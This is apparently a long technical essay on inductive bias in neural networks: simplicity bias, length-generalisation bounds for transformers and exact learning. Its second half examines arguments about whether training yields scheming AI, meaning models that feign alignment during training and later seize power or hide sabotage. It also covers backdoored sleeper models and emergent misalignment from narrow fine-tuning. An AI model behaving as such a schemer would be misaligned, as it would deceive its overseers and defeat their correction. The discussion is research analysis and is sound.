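A simplicity bias helps only when the correct function is simpler than the alternatives that fit. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined each picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, always pairing the same digit with the same type of vehicle. Either half was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the trained networks' accuracy to about the level of guessing, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed it. The networks had relied on the digits, so a small generalisation gap was not evidence that they could tell cars from trucks.

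Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account of which feature a network will use. A learner that compresses the labels pays a fixed number of bits to describe its rule, plus some bits for every label that the rule predicts imperfectly. Take three rules with invented costs:

| Rule uses | Bits to describe the rule | Extra bits per example |
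|---|---|---|
| Colour | 500 | 0.5 |
| Shape | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Watermark | 50,000 | 0 |

Colour gives the shortest total description for up to 11,250 examples, shape for between 11,250 and 450,000, and the watermark for more than 450,000. If only shape remains informative after training, both too little and too much data lead to the wrong rule.

The researchers tested this with MNIST digits, which networks had to classify as small or large. Each digit also had a colour correlated with its label in the training data, and a watermark from a bank of patterns. The watermark predicted the label well once a network had memorised the patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one series of experiments and from shape to the watermark in another. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were more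 gradual than predicted, since a network can use two features at once.

Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule by training the same kind of network on data in which only that rule's feature was informative, and adding up the network's excess loss on new examples as it learned. By this measure, a short rule is one the network learns from few examples. The correlation is therefore good evidence that networks first use the features they learn fastest, but weaker evidence that they prefer functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. The theory also assumes that features are separate, which is rarely true of real images.

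### The simplest rule that fits every short input

A preference for simple functions can also lead to the correct one, provided that every simpler function gets at least one training example wrong. The clearest results concern length generalisation, in which a model learns from short inputs and must then be correct on longer ones.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study a learner that receives the correct label for every binary string up to length N and returns the least complex function that fits. Let c be the complexity of the correct function. If every pair of different functions of complexity c or less disagrees on at least one string of length N or less, then every wrong function that is as simple as the correct one, or simpler, mislabels a training string. The learner therefore returns the correct function. If some pair agrees on all the training strings,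 no learner can return the correct function in both cases, so no other method can guarantee success with shorter strings.

Finite automata are one example. These are machines that read a string one character at a time and whose only memory is which of c states they are in. Training on all strings up to length N = 2c − 2 is enough to guarantee the correct rule. Consider the rule that accepts a string of 0s and 1s unless it contains nine or more 1s, which takes ten states. If the data include only strings up to length 8, the one-state rule "accept everything" fits them all, so the learner returns it, and it is wrong on nearly every random string of 100 characters. Training on all strings up to length 18 guarantees the correct rule, but there are 524,287 of them. For 50 states, the guarantee needs all strings up to length 98, about 6 × 10^29.

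For transformers, the relevant measure of complexity comes from C-RASP, a small programming language. Its programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. One-layer programs can test, for example, whether more than half of the characters are 1s. The rules "more than 1/2 are 1s" and "more than 50/99 are 1s" agree on every string shorter than 99 characters, but they disagree on about 12% of random strings of 1,000 characters. As the numbers in such rules grow, longer training strings are needed to tell the rules apart.

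In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) settled how long training strings must be for larger programs. The table combines their results with those of Chen and colleagues.

| Function class | Size of the correct function | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 |
| C-RASP, one layer | numbers up to T | proportional to T² |
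| C-RASP, two layers, restricted form | numbers up to T, K counts in the first layer | T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP, two or more layers | length of the program | no computable limit |
| Transformers with fixed precision | length of the equivalent program | exponential in that length |

For each program length, some finite training length is enough, but no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length in general for C-RASP with two or more layers. Such an algorithm would also let us decide whether any given program accepts at least one string, by checking every string up to that length. This is impossible because two-layer programs can encode polynomial equations, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution. With fixed precision, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it must be exponential.

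### Guarantees for transformers and tests of them

These results assume a learner that searches through programs, whereas practitioners train transformers by gradient descent. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes somewhat closer to practice by studying an idealised learner that chooses among transformers. For each maximum length n, the learner chooses a transformer that is right on every input up to length n/2 and nearly minimises a penalty. The penalty increases with the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights, and it discourages attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program with limited use of positions can compute the correct function, then for every sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n.

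The proof works because the penalty leaves only a finite number of algorithms to consider. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite length, so once the training inputs are longer than all these lengths, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem does not specify how large n must be. It also assumes that the model fits every short input perfectly, and it relies on a penalty that ordinary training does not use, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights keep attention between distant positions small.

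The experiments used ordinary training with AdamW. On 17 simple languages, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 characters and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed where no program exists. (The researchers chose each network's settings partly by its accuracy on lengths up to 100, so the test is slightly easier than it looks.)

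One of the failures shows how much the measure of simplicity matters. The task was to recognise strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last letter other than e is b. An automaton needs only two states for this, but no C-RASP program of the permitted kind can do it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) makes a similar comparison for a function that is true only when all 20 of its binary digits are 1. The shortest program in a related language correctly predicted a transformer's behaviour outside its training data, but the polynomial of lowest degree did not. The two measures can easily conflict. If the last digit were 1 in every training input, a polynomial of degree 19 could ignore that digit and still fit, while a program that checks every digit may be shorter than one that skips the last.

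C-RASP cannot express parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of a's, and transformers fail to generalise on it. If no string may have more than k a's, C-RASP can express the task, but transformers still fail at k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this failure by the number of examples required. They prove that a learner needs to see only strings with short compressed descriptions, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". This reduces the number of strings sufficient for fixed-precision transformers from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program.

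For bounded parity, the program grows with k, so the sufficient number of strings is exponential in k. A program that only checks whether a string has more than k a's just has to store k, which takes about log k bits, so a number of strings polynomial in k is enough. Transformers did generalise much better on this second task. The explanation is plausible, but an upper bound on the number of examples needed does not prove that bounded parity requires that many. The explanation also weakens the original prediction, because the existence of a program no longer implies that transformers will generalise in any practical experiment.

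### Longer examples or more of them

Training on long inputs is unnecessary if short ones have the same effect on the network. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) applies this idea to transformers with one or two layers. If a network's output depends on the proportions of different letters, a string of a million letters can be replaced by a much shorter one with nearly the same proportions. Two such networks that agree on the short string must then nearly agree on the long one. For one layer at fixed precision, the sufficient training length includes a factor that grows with the sixth power of the number of possible tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, that factor alone is about 1.6 × 10^28, so the formula helps identify which tasks need longer inputs but is too large to set a training length for a language model.

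Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, drop the assumption that the learner sees every short string. Their main learner uses random-weight sampling, and the training data are N random strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of s letters. They compare the trained transformer with the correct one using an automaton that reads a string and detects whether the two have disagreed. Once this automaton leaves a state it never returns, and C is an upper limit on the number of changes of state it can make. With high probability, the error rate on random strings of any greater maximum length is at most

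(s/(s − 1)) × B / (N × a(K))

Here B depends on the sizes of the two transformers, and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. The value a(K) is also the minimum probability that a random string of K letters takes the automaton as far as it will ever go.

For two letters and C = 20, the table shows how a longer training length reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee.

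| Training length K | a(K) | Strings needed, relative to K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 1,050,000 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 0.997 | 1 |

At length 20, the strings that could expose a disagreement may be as rare as one in a million, and the sample usually contains none of them, as with the altered inputs at the start of this section. Doubling the length makes them common. Below length 20, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many strings the learner sees. In experiments on small transformers, longer strings could also be much more useful than a larger number of short ones with the same total number of letters.

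The choice of learner affects B. If training could return any network that fits, B would grow roughly with the square of the trained network's width. With random-weight sampling, it grows with the product of that width and the width of the smallest network that computes the correct function. A large weight space contains many weight settings that compute a small network's function, so random sampling is more likely to find it. An inductive bias towards functions that occupy a large volume of weight space therefore provably reduces the data needed here, though it is uncertain whether gradient descent has the same bias.

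The guarantee applies to transformers with fixed precision and no explicit position information. For a real language model, the formulas for C would give an extremely large length, even if a much shorter one would be enough. The guaranteed error rate is also an average over random strings, so the model could still make mistakes on rare ones.

### Exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that some tasks call for a different goal, exact learning, which requires the right answer on every input. An exact learner minimises the largest expected loss on any single input. This is equivalent to minimising the worst error rate over all input distributions, because a distribution can put all its probability on one input.

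Two functions of 40 binary digits, read as two 20-digit numbers, illustrate the difference between average accuracy and exact learning. One function is true when the left number is greater than the right, and the other when it is greater or equal. Both are linear, and each is true for about half of all inputs. They disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A learner that returns the wrong function therefore has excellent average accuracy but fails at exact learning.

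Their general theorem is a version of the argument about rare inputs. Let q be the smallest probability with which two functions in a class disagree. A sample of fewer than 1/(2q) examples has at least an even chance of containing no input on which the pair with that probability disagrees. The learner then has the same information whichever of the two is correct, so it fails with probability at least 1/4 for at least one of them. In the example, this applies to samples of fewer than 524,288. An inductive bias that favours one function makes the learner fail if the other is correct.

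Common networks do not have even that bias here. Swapping the two numbers and reversing every label turns "greater or equal" into "greater". A fully connected network with symmetric random starting weights treats input positions alike and labels alike, so if no training example has two equal numbers, it is equally likely to return either function. György and colleagues prove that at most 82 well-chosen examples are enough to identify any linear target on 40 digits if the learner returns the linear function with the largest margin. But choosing those examples requires knowing the target, and the researchers expect a neural network to do badly with so few.

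György and colleagues attribute language models' errors in deductive reasoning to the statistical approach to training. They cite experiments in which transformers solved simple logic problems perfectly on new examples from the training distribution but did no better than guessing on another distribution. Their theorem shows only that low average error on random examples does not imply correctness on every input. It does not show how often a particular language model will fail, and they acknowledge that newer models often fix reported errors. The goal of correctness on every input also suits only some tasks. The rules of arithmetic determine the right answer to every sum, but in image recognition only the labelled data define what is correct.

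## Arguments from inductive bias about the goals a model learns

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had learned a goal that fitted the training levels but that their designers had not intended. Some researchers worry about a more dangerous case, in which a capable model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training only to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on how likely training is to produce one.

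A schemer and a well-intentioned model can behave identically throughout training. They can then have the same training error and the same true risk, so a generalisation bound gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. An argument about which one training produces needs a measure that weights functions, a reason to think training follows this measure, and a way to tell which functions have which goals.

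### The counting argument

Carlsmith considers models that pursue goals, understand that they are in training, and have trained on long and varied tasks. The strict version of his counting argument has four steps:

- A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
- A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current training task, because earning high reward now helps it to pursue that goal later.
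- So, of the possible models that earn high reward, more are schemers than non-schemers.
- Other things being equal, we should expect SGD to return a schemer.

Carlsmith is more convinced by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to scheme and still earn high reward, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them all. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

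In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would show that networks always memorise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that memorises its training examples can give any answers on other inputs. More functions therefore memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning SGD should return one that memorises.

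One example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set had 992 pairs. Of the functions that fit all 992, only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets at least half of the other sums right, yet trained networks generalise on this task.

Networks can also represent functions that fail to generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for mistakes on held-out data, and found weights with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy, and many of the weights that generalised badly were close to those SGD found.

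The strict argument fails at its last step, which infers the probability of possibilities from their number. That step uses a principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability, so the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide models into schemers and non-schemers, the probability of scheming is one half. If we then split the non-schemers into models whose goal is what their trainers want and models whose only goal is reward, it falls to a third. If we instead count goals one by one, it rises almost to one.

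We can infer less about schemers from the comparison with memorisation. A memorising network makes many mistakes on new examples from the training distribution, but a schemer need not make any. SGD's success in avoiding memorisation is therefore evidence of a bias towards functions with low true risk, and both a schemer and a well-intentioned model can have low true risk.

### Uncertainty about the bias

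In the discussion under the essay, Carlsmith replied that the hazy argument is based on uncertainty about SGD's bias and doesn't assume that SGD chooses at random. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, and we know only that Bob ate at one of these restaurants. We should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food, even though he probably didn't choose at random. If we then learn that he went golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn little about his taste in food. Carlsmith thinks we similarly learn little about schemers from the fact that SGD does not overfit, unless someone can identify a specific bias that explains both. He accepts that direct evidence about the bias would quickly outweigh any count of the possibilities.

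Belrose responds to a similar example, about murder suspects, by saying that individual people are a natural unit to count, while goals have no such unit. This is a good objection to putting a number on the hazy argument. The argument still gives a reason not to dismiss scheming, and Carlsmith describes it in much the same way, as a move towards agnosticism.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for schemers is not enough to support an estimate this low, which also needs positive evidence that training avoids them. They do mention some such evidence, which is that networks prefer low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the input changes a little. A schemer must instead change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape.

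However, the theorems about low frequencies cover very wide networks whose features hardly change during training. In a network that learns its own features, a small cue in the text can make a large difference to later layers. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared in the text, and found that the behaviour survived later safety training. This shows that networks can learn and keep such functions, but not that ordinary training would lead to them.

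### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger's main reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted programs or weight settings rather than functions, since many different programs or weight settings can compute the same function.

Suppose a computer reads a string of N random bits as a program and ignores everything after the program ends. 2^(N−L) of the possible strings then start with any given program of L bits. If the data points lie on a straight line, a program that computes the line might take 100 bits. A program that memorises the points can give any answers elsewhere, but it has to list the points, which might take 500 bits. With these figures, 2^400 times as many strings compute the line as memorise the points. Counting programs therefore predicts generalisation, so the argument about memorisation fails.

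Belrose replied that this count has a strong bias towards short programs built into it, so it is no longer an appeal to indifference. She added that training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, and does not search over programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that program length is only a convenient model, that researchers can easily restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and that any measure which predicts memorisation is clearly wrong for neural networks.

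Belrose is right that results about programs do not automatically apply to networks. The closest counterpart for a network of fixed size is the probability that random weights compute a given function. In the sampling experiments, this prior favoured simple functions, and in some of them SGD roughly followed it. So, as Hubinger claims, counting weight settings can predict generalisation where counting functions cannot. But those experiments used small problems, such as labelling strings of seven bits, and did not measure the probability of functions that scheme. Another participant similarly complained that we know too little about how weights map to behaviour to do this counting.

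### The simplicity argument

Hubinger had set out a fuller argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, in which he used the term "deceptive alignment" for scheming. The talk assumes training so thorough that every successful model fully understands what its trainers want, and it compares three kinds of model that do what they want. One has the trainers' goal built in. Another has a pointer to the goal, as a person might resolve to follow the Bible and then study what it requires. A schemer has some other long-term goal and complies so that it can pursue that goal later. The argument has four premises:

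- All successful models need about the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so their complexity differs mainly in their goals.
- A built-in goal or an accurate pointer takes more bits to specify as the trainers' goal becomes more complex.
- A schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest, so the length of its goal stays the same.
- Training favours models with short descriptions.

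If all four are true, training on a sufficiently complex goal will tend to produce a schemer. Hubinger is less worried about training a model only to predict text, because that goal is simple.

Carlsmith doubts that a schemer's goal takes many fewer weights to encode than the goal its trainers want. A schemer also has to understand what its trainers want, so it already represents that concept somewhere. The only weights it can save are those that turn a concept into a goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Assuming one weight per bit, Carlsmith estimates a saving of at most about 50 weights, or one in every 20 billion for a model with a trillion weights.

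Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training responds to complexity. Carlsmith thinks the most convincing reason for a simplicity bias is that a simpler algorithm frees weights for other useful work, and freeing 50 weights out of a trillion would make almost no difference. If training instead returned each model with a probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is its description length, the size of the whole model would be irrelevant, and a 50-bit advantage would favour a given schemer over a given non-schemer by about 10^15 to one. Hubinger's reasoning is closer to this second view. He suggests that developers might easily overcome a bias of 10 bits towards deception, but might have to change training fundamentally to overcome one of 10,000.

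Whether one goal is 50 bits shorter than another also depends on the language used to describe them. Translating between ordinary programming languages can add thousands of bits, so a goal that is 50 bits shorter in one language may be longer in another. The relevant language is the one that matches the bias of training, and neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith has measured the length of any goal in that language.

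Carlsmith also notes that if simplicity alone determined the goal, a schemer would have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever its training was about. A model trained to collect gold coins might have the goal of maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe. In most accounts of scheming, the goal is more closely related to training, such as collecting gold for ever. But if relevance to training makes a goal easier to learn, it should also make the trainers' intended goal easier to learn.

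Belrose and Pope also parody this argument. In their version, a memorising network could return a constant everywhere outside its training set, which sounds simpler than generalising. This parody is weaker than their first because the network would also have to store the training labels as exceptions to the constant, which makes its description long.

### Where a function keeps its goal

The premise that models differ only in their goals implies that the goal is a separate part that we could replace without changing the rest. Hubinger presents this as a simplification, but Belrose and Pope reject it. They think a trained network has many habits that depend on context, and that a goal is a description people give to the resulting behaviour. On their view, it makes no sense to count goals first and derive behaviour from them.

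The theories of generalisation do not settle this, because they assign probabilities or complexities to functions or weights, which are not labelled with goals. We could define a schemer by its behaviour, as a function that is safe on every training input but seizes power on some other input. That definition would include functions that do something harmful on a strange input without any plan, so we could learn little about strategic deception from the number or total probability of the functions that fit it. If we instead define a schemer by its internal reasoning, we need a way to recognise that reasoning in the weights.

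Carlsmith notes that the simplicity argument is weaker without a fully separate goal, though he does not require one. Planning to deceive may need its own machinery, so a schemer could still be the more complex model even if its goal is simpler.

### The cost of extra reasoning

Scheming needs extra computation, even if it needs no extra machinery. A schemer has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and it has to check whether to stop cooperating yet. If it also sabotages its work before then, it has to hide the sabotage. The speed argument is that training will favour models that don't need this extra computation.

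Carlsmith uses deliberately rough numbers to compare the burden of extra reasoning with the benefit of a simpler goal. Suppose a network can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence and needs 10 of them to decide to cooperate. The decision then uses 0.1% of its sequential computation. He estimates the benefit generously, ignoring the possibility of reusing a concept. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, so leaving one out saves 0.0001% of the weights. Carlsmith concludes that the burden of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

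These percentages measure different resources, and none of the theory provides a way to convert between them. A standard network also performs the same number of steps whether or not it schemes, so the extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it displaces something useful. The network might do this reasoning in parallel with other work, or store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights, which would save time but add complexity. Carlsmith raises these difficulties himself, and thinks that both effects could easily be smaller than those of ordinary choices such as when to stop training.

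Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower but doubts that developers can use this against them, because he thinks a strong preference for fast algorithms makes models less accurate. His evidence is a double descent curve for language models trained to translate, in which the smallest model that fitted the training data had the worst test error. This is weak evidence about speed, since linear models show the same peak in test error for reasons unrelated to speed, and a smaller network does not necessarily use a faster algorithm.

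### The route that training takes

The counting, simplicity and speed arguments all compare finished models, regardless of how training reaches them. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that different training paths lead to similar models, citing grokking and the evidence that SGD resembles random sampling. But fine-tuned copies of BERT with nearly identical test scores can behave very differently on other inputs, so he also gave an argument for the case in which the training path matters.

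In this argument, a model first learns rough goals that work well enough, such as moving right in CoinRun. Correcting them takes many small changes, each of which helps less than the last. Meanwhile, the model learns about the world, including how its own training works. Gradient descent can then improve performance quickly by making one of the rough goals long-term. The model will work out that it should do what its trainers want for now, and will do so as well as its knowledge allows. Correcting the goal then no longer improves performance, so the goal doesn't change.

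The theorems about gradient descent show that the starting weights can determine which solution training reaches, but not that this particular route exists. Gradient descent responds to the effect of small changes in the weights, so the argument requires that making a goal slightly more long-term already improves performance. This change might instead make the model perform worse until its plans are good enough to include cooperation. The argument also requires the change to be easier than improving a pointer to the intended goal. Hubinger supports this with a plausible story but no measurements.

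### Simple solutions that are slightly wrong

In the arguments about schemers, the unwanted model fits the training data as well as the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a problem that can occur even when it fits them slightly worse. Suppose the training data are so thorough that only the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss. By the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner with n examples will still favour a simpler, misaligned solution as long as

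n/ln n < (difference in learning coefficients)/(difference in loss)

if we ignore the smaller terms. Suppose the misaligned solution has an extra loss of one nat on one input in 10,000, and its learning coefficient is lower by 150. The learner then favours it until there are about 26 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen when developers train a model on thousands of pages of detailed rules. A rough shortcut might satisfy most of the rules and be much simpler than following them all.

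If a schemer fits the data exactly as well as the aligned model, the difference in loss is zero. If the schemer also has the lower learning coefficient, more data of the same kind would never reverse a preference for it. It is unknown whether a schemer does have the lower coefficient. The formula shows that a preference for simple, misaligned solutions is possible, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not estimate the coefficients of aligned and misaligned behaviour in any model.

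The formula also describes Bayesian learning, and they acknowledge that SGD may not find the solutions it favours. As evidence that the two are similar, they cite work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to one with a higher estimate. In that case, however, the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised, so a preference for simple solutions can prevent a bad outcome as well as cause one.

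### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence about which behaviour a language model learns when its training data allow several. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also became hostile on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

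*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the broad change happens. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. The model was still broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, and with a smaller share it did not effectively learn either the bad medical advice or the general misalignment.

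Researchers trained a narrow model, meant to give bad advice only about medicine, by penalising the KL divergence between its answers and the original model's answers on other subjects. It gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The original model could therefore learn the narrow behaviour, but ordinary fine-tuning, without the penalty, led to general misalignment.

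Turner, Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions using three kinds of fine-tuning, each applied only to layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One added a single vector to the model's activations, and the others used rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA adapters. They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the medical data. The narrow solution usually needed a larger weight norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's lowest.

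To test stability, they mixed each solution x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

As ε increased, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster than that of the general solution in all three cases. After the penalty was removed, further training from the narrow solution returned the model to the general one.

Part of the result may come from ordinary minimisation of the loss rather than a preference for small norms, because the general solution also fitted the medical data better. An inductive bias, in the strict sense, determines which function a model learns among those that fit equally well.

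One hypothesis, from the discussion under the post, is that a narrow model has to judge whether each question is medical and sometimes gets this wrong. Suppose it misjudges one question in 100 and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.0001. This adds about 0.09 nats to its average loss, an increase that a model giving bad advice on every subject avoids. A participant objected that language models recognise medical questions easily. Others replied that even slight doubt, such as whether jaw pain is a medical or a dental problem, raises the loss.

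Other results support the idea that the general solution is the easy one to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had earlier found that different emergently misaligned models converge to similar internal representations of misalignment.

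*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced broad misalignment, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the lengths were evened out, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, so claims about how permanent the effect is need careful controls.

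Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a rule which applies everywhere can be easier to learn than a rule with a condition. The models in these experiments are not schemers, since their training rewarded bad answers and they misbehave openly. A schemer appears to follow a conditional rule, which is to behave well unless it has a safe opportunity not to. On this description, the experiments are mild evidence against scheming. But a schemer could also pursue one goal everywhere and work out by reasoning when to cooperate, without a separate rule for each situation. The experiments do not show which description would fit a more capable model.

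### Pretrained concepts and personas

Some researchers think that a general preference for simple functions explains these traits at the wrong level. In the discussion of Turner and Soligo's results, supporters of the persona hypothesis argued that a language model learns from human text what different kinds of character are like. They argued that fine-tuning on harmful answers then moves the model towards a malicious character, because a small change in character affects many answers at once.

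Another participant objected that comparing "be misaligned" with "be misaligned if the question is medical" assumes what needs explaining, which is why bad medical advice and hateful politics belong to one concept in the model at all. A possible answer is that they often occur together in pretraining text, but Turner and Soligo leave the question open.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues provide some evidence that the pretrained model affects how aligned its answers are after narrow fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from them how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This correlation does not show that the model represents a persona.

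The concepts in a pretrained model are part of the inductive bias of fine-tuning, in the broad sense, because they help determine which function fine-tuning returns. Counts of possible goals, programs or random weights don't include these concepts. A measure for fine-tuning would have to start from the pretrained weights, as the bound for Qwen3.5-4B did. Even then, a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, since a single rank-1 change to the weights can make a language model broadly misaligned.
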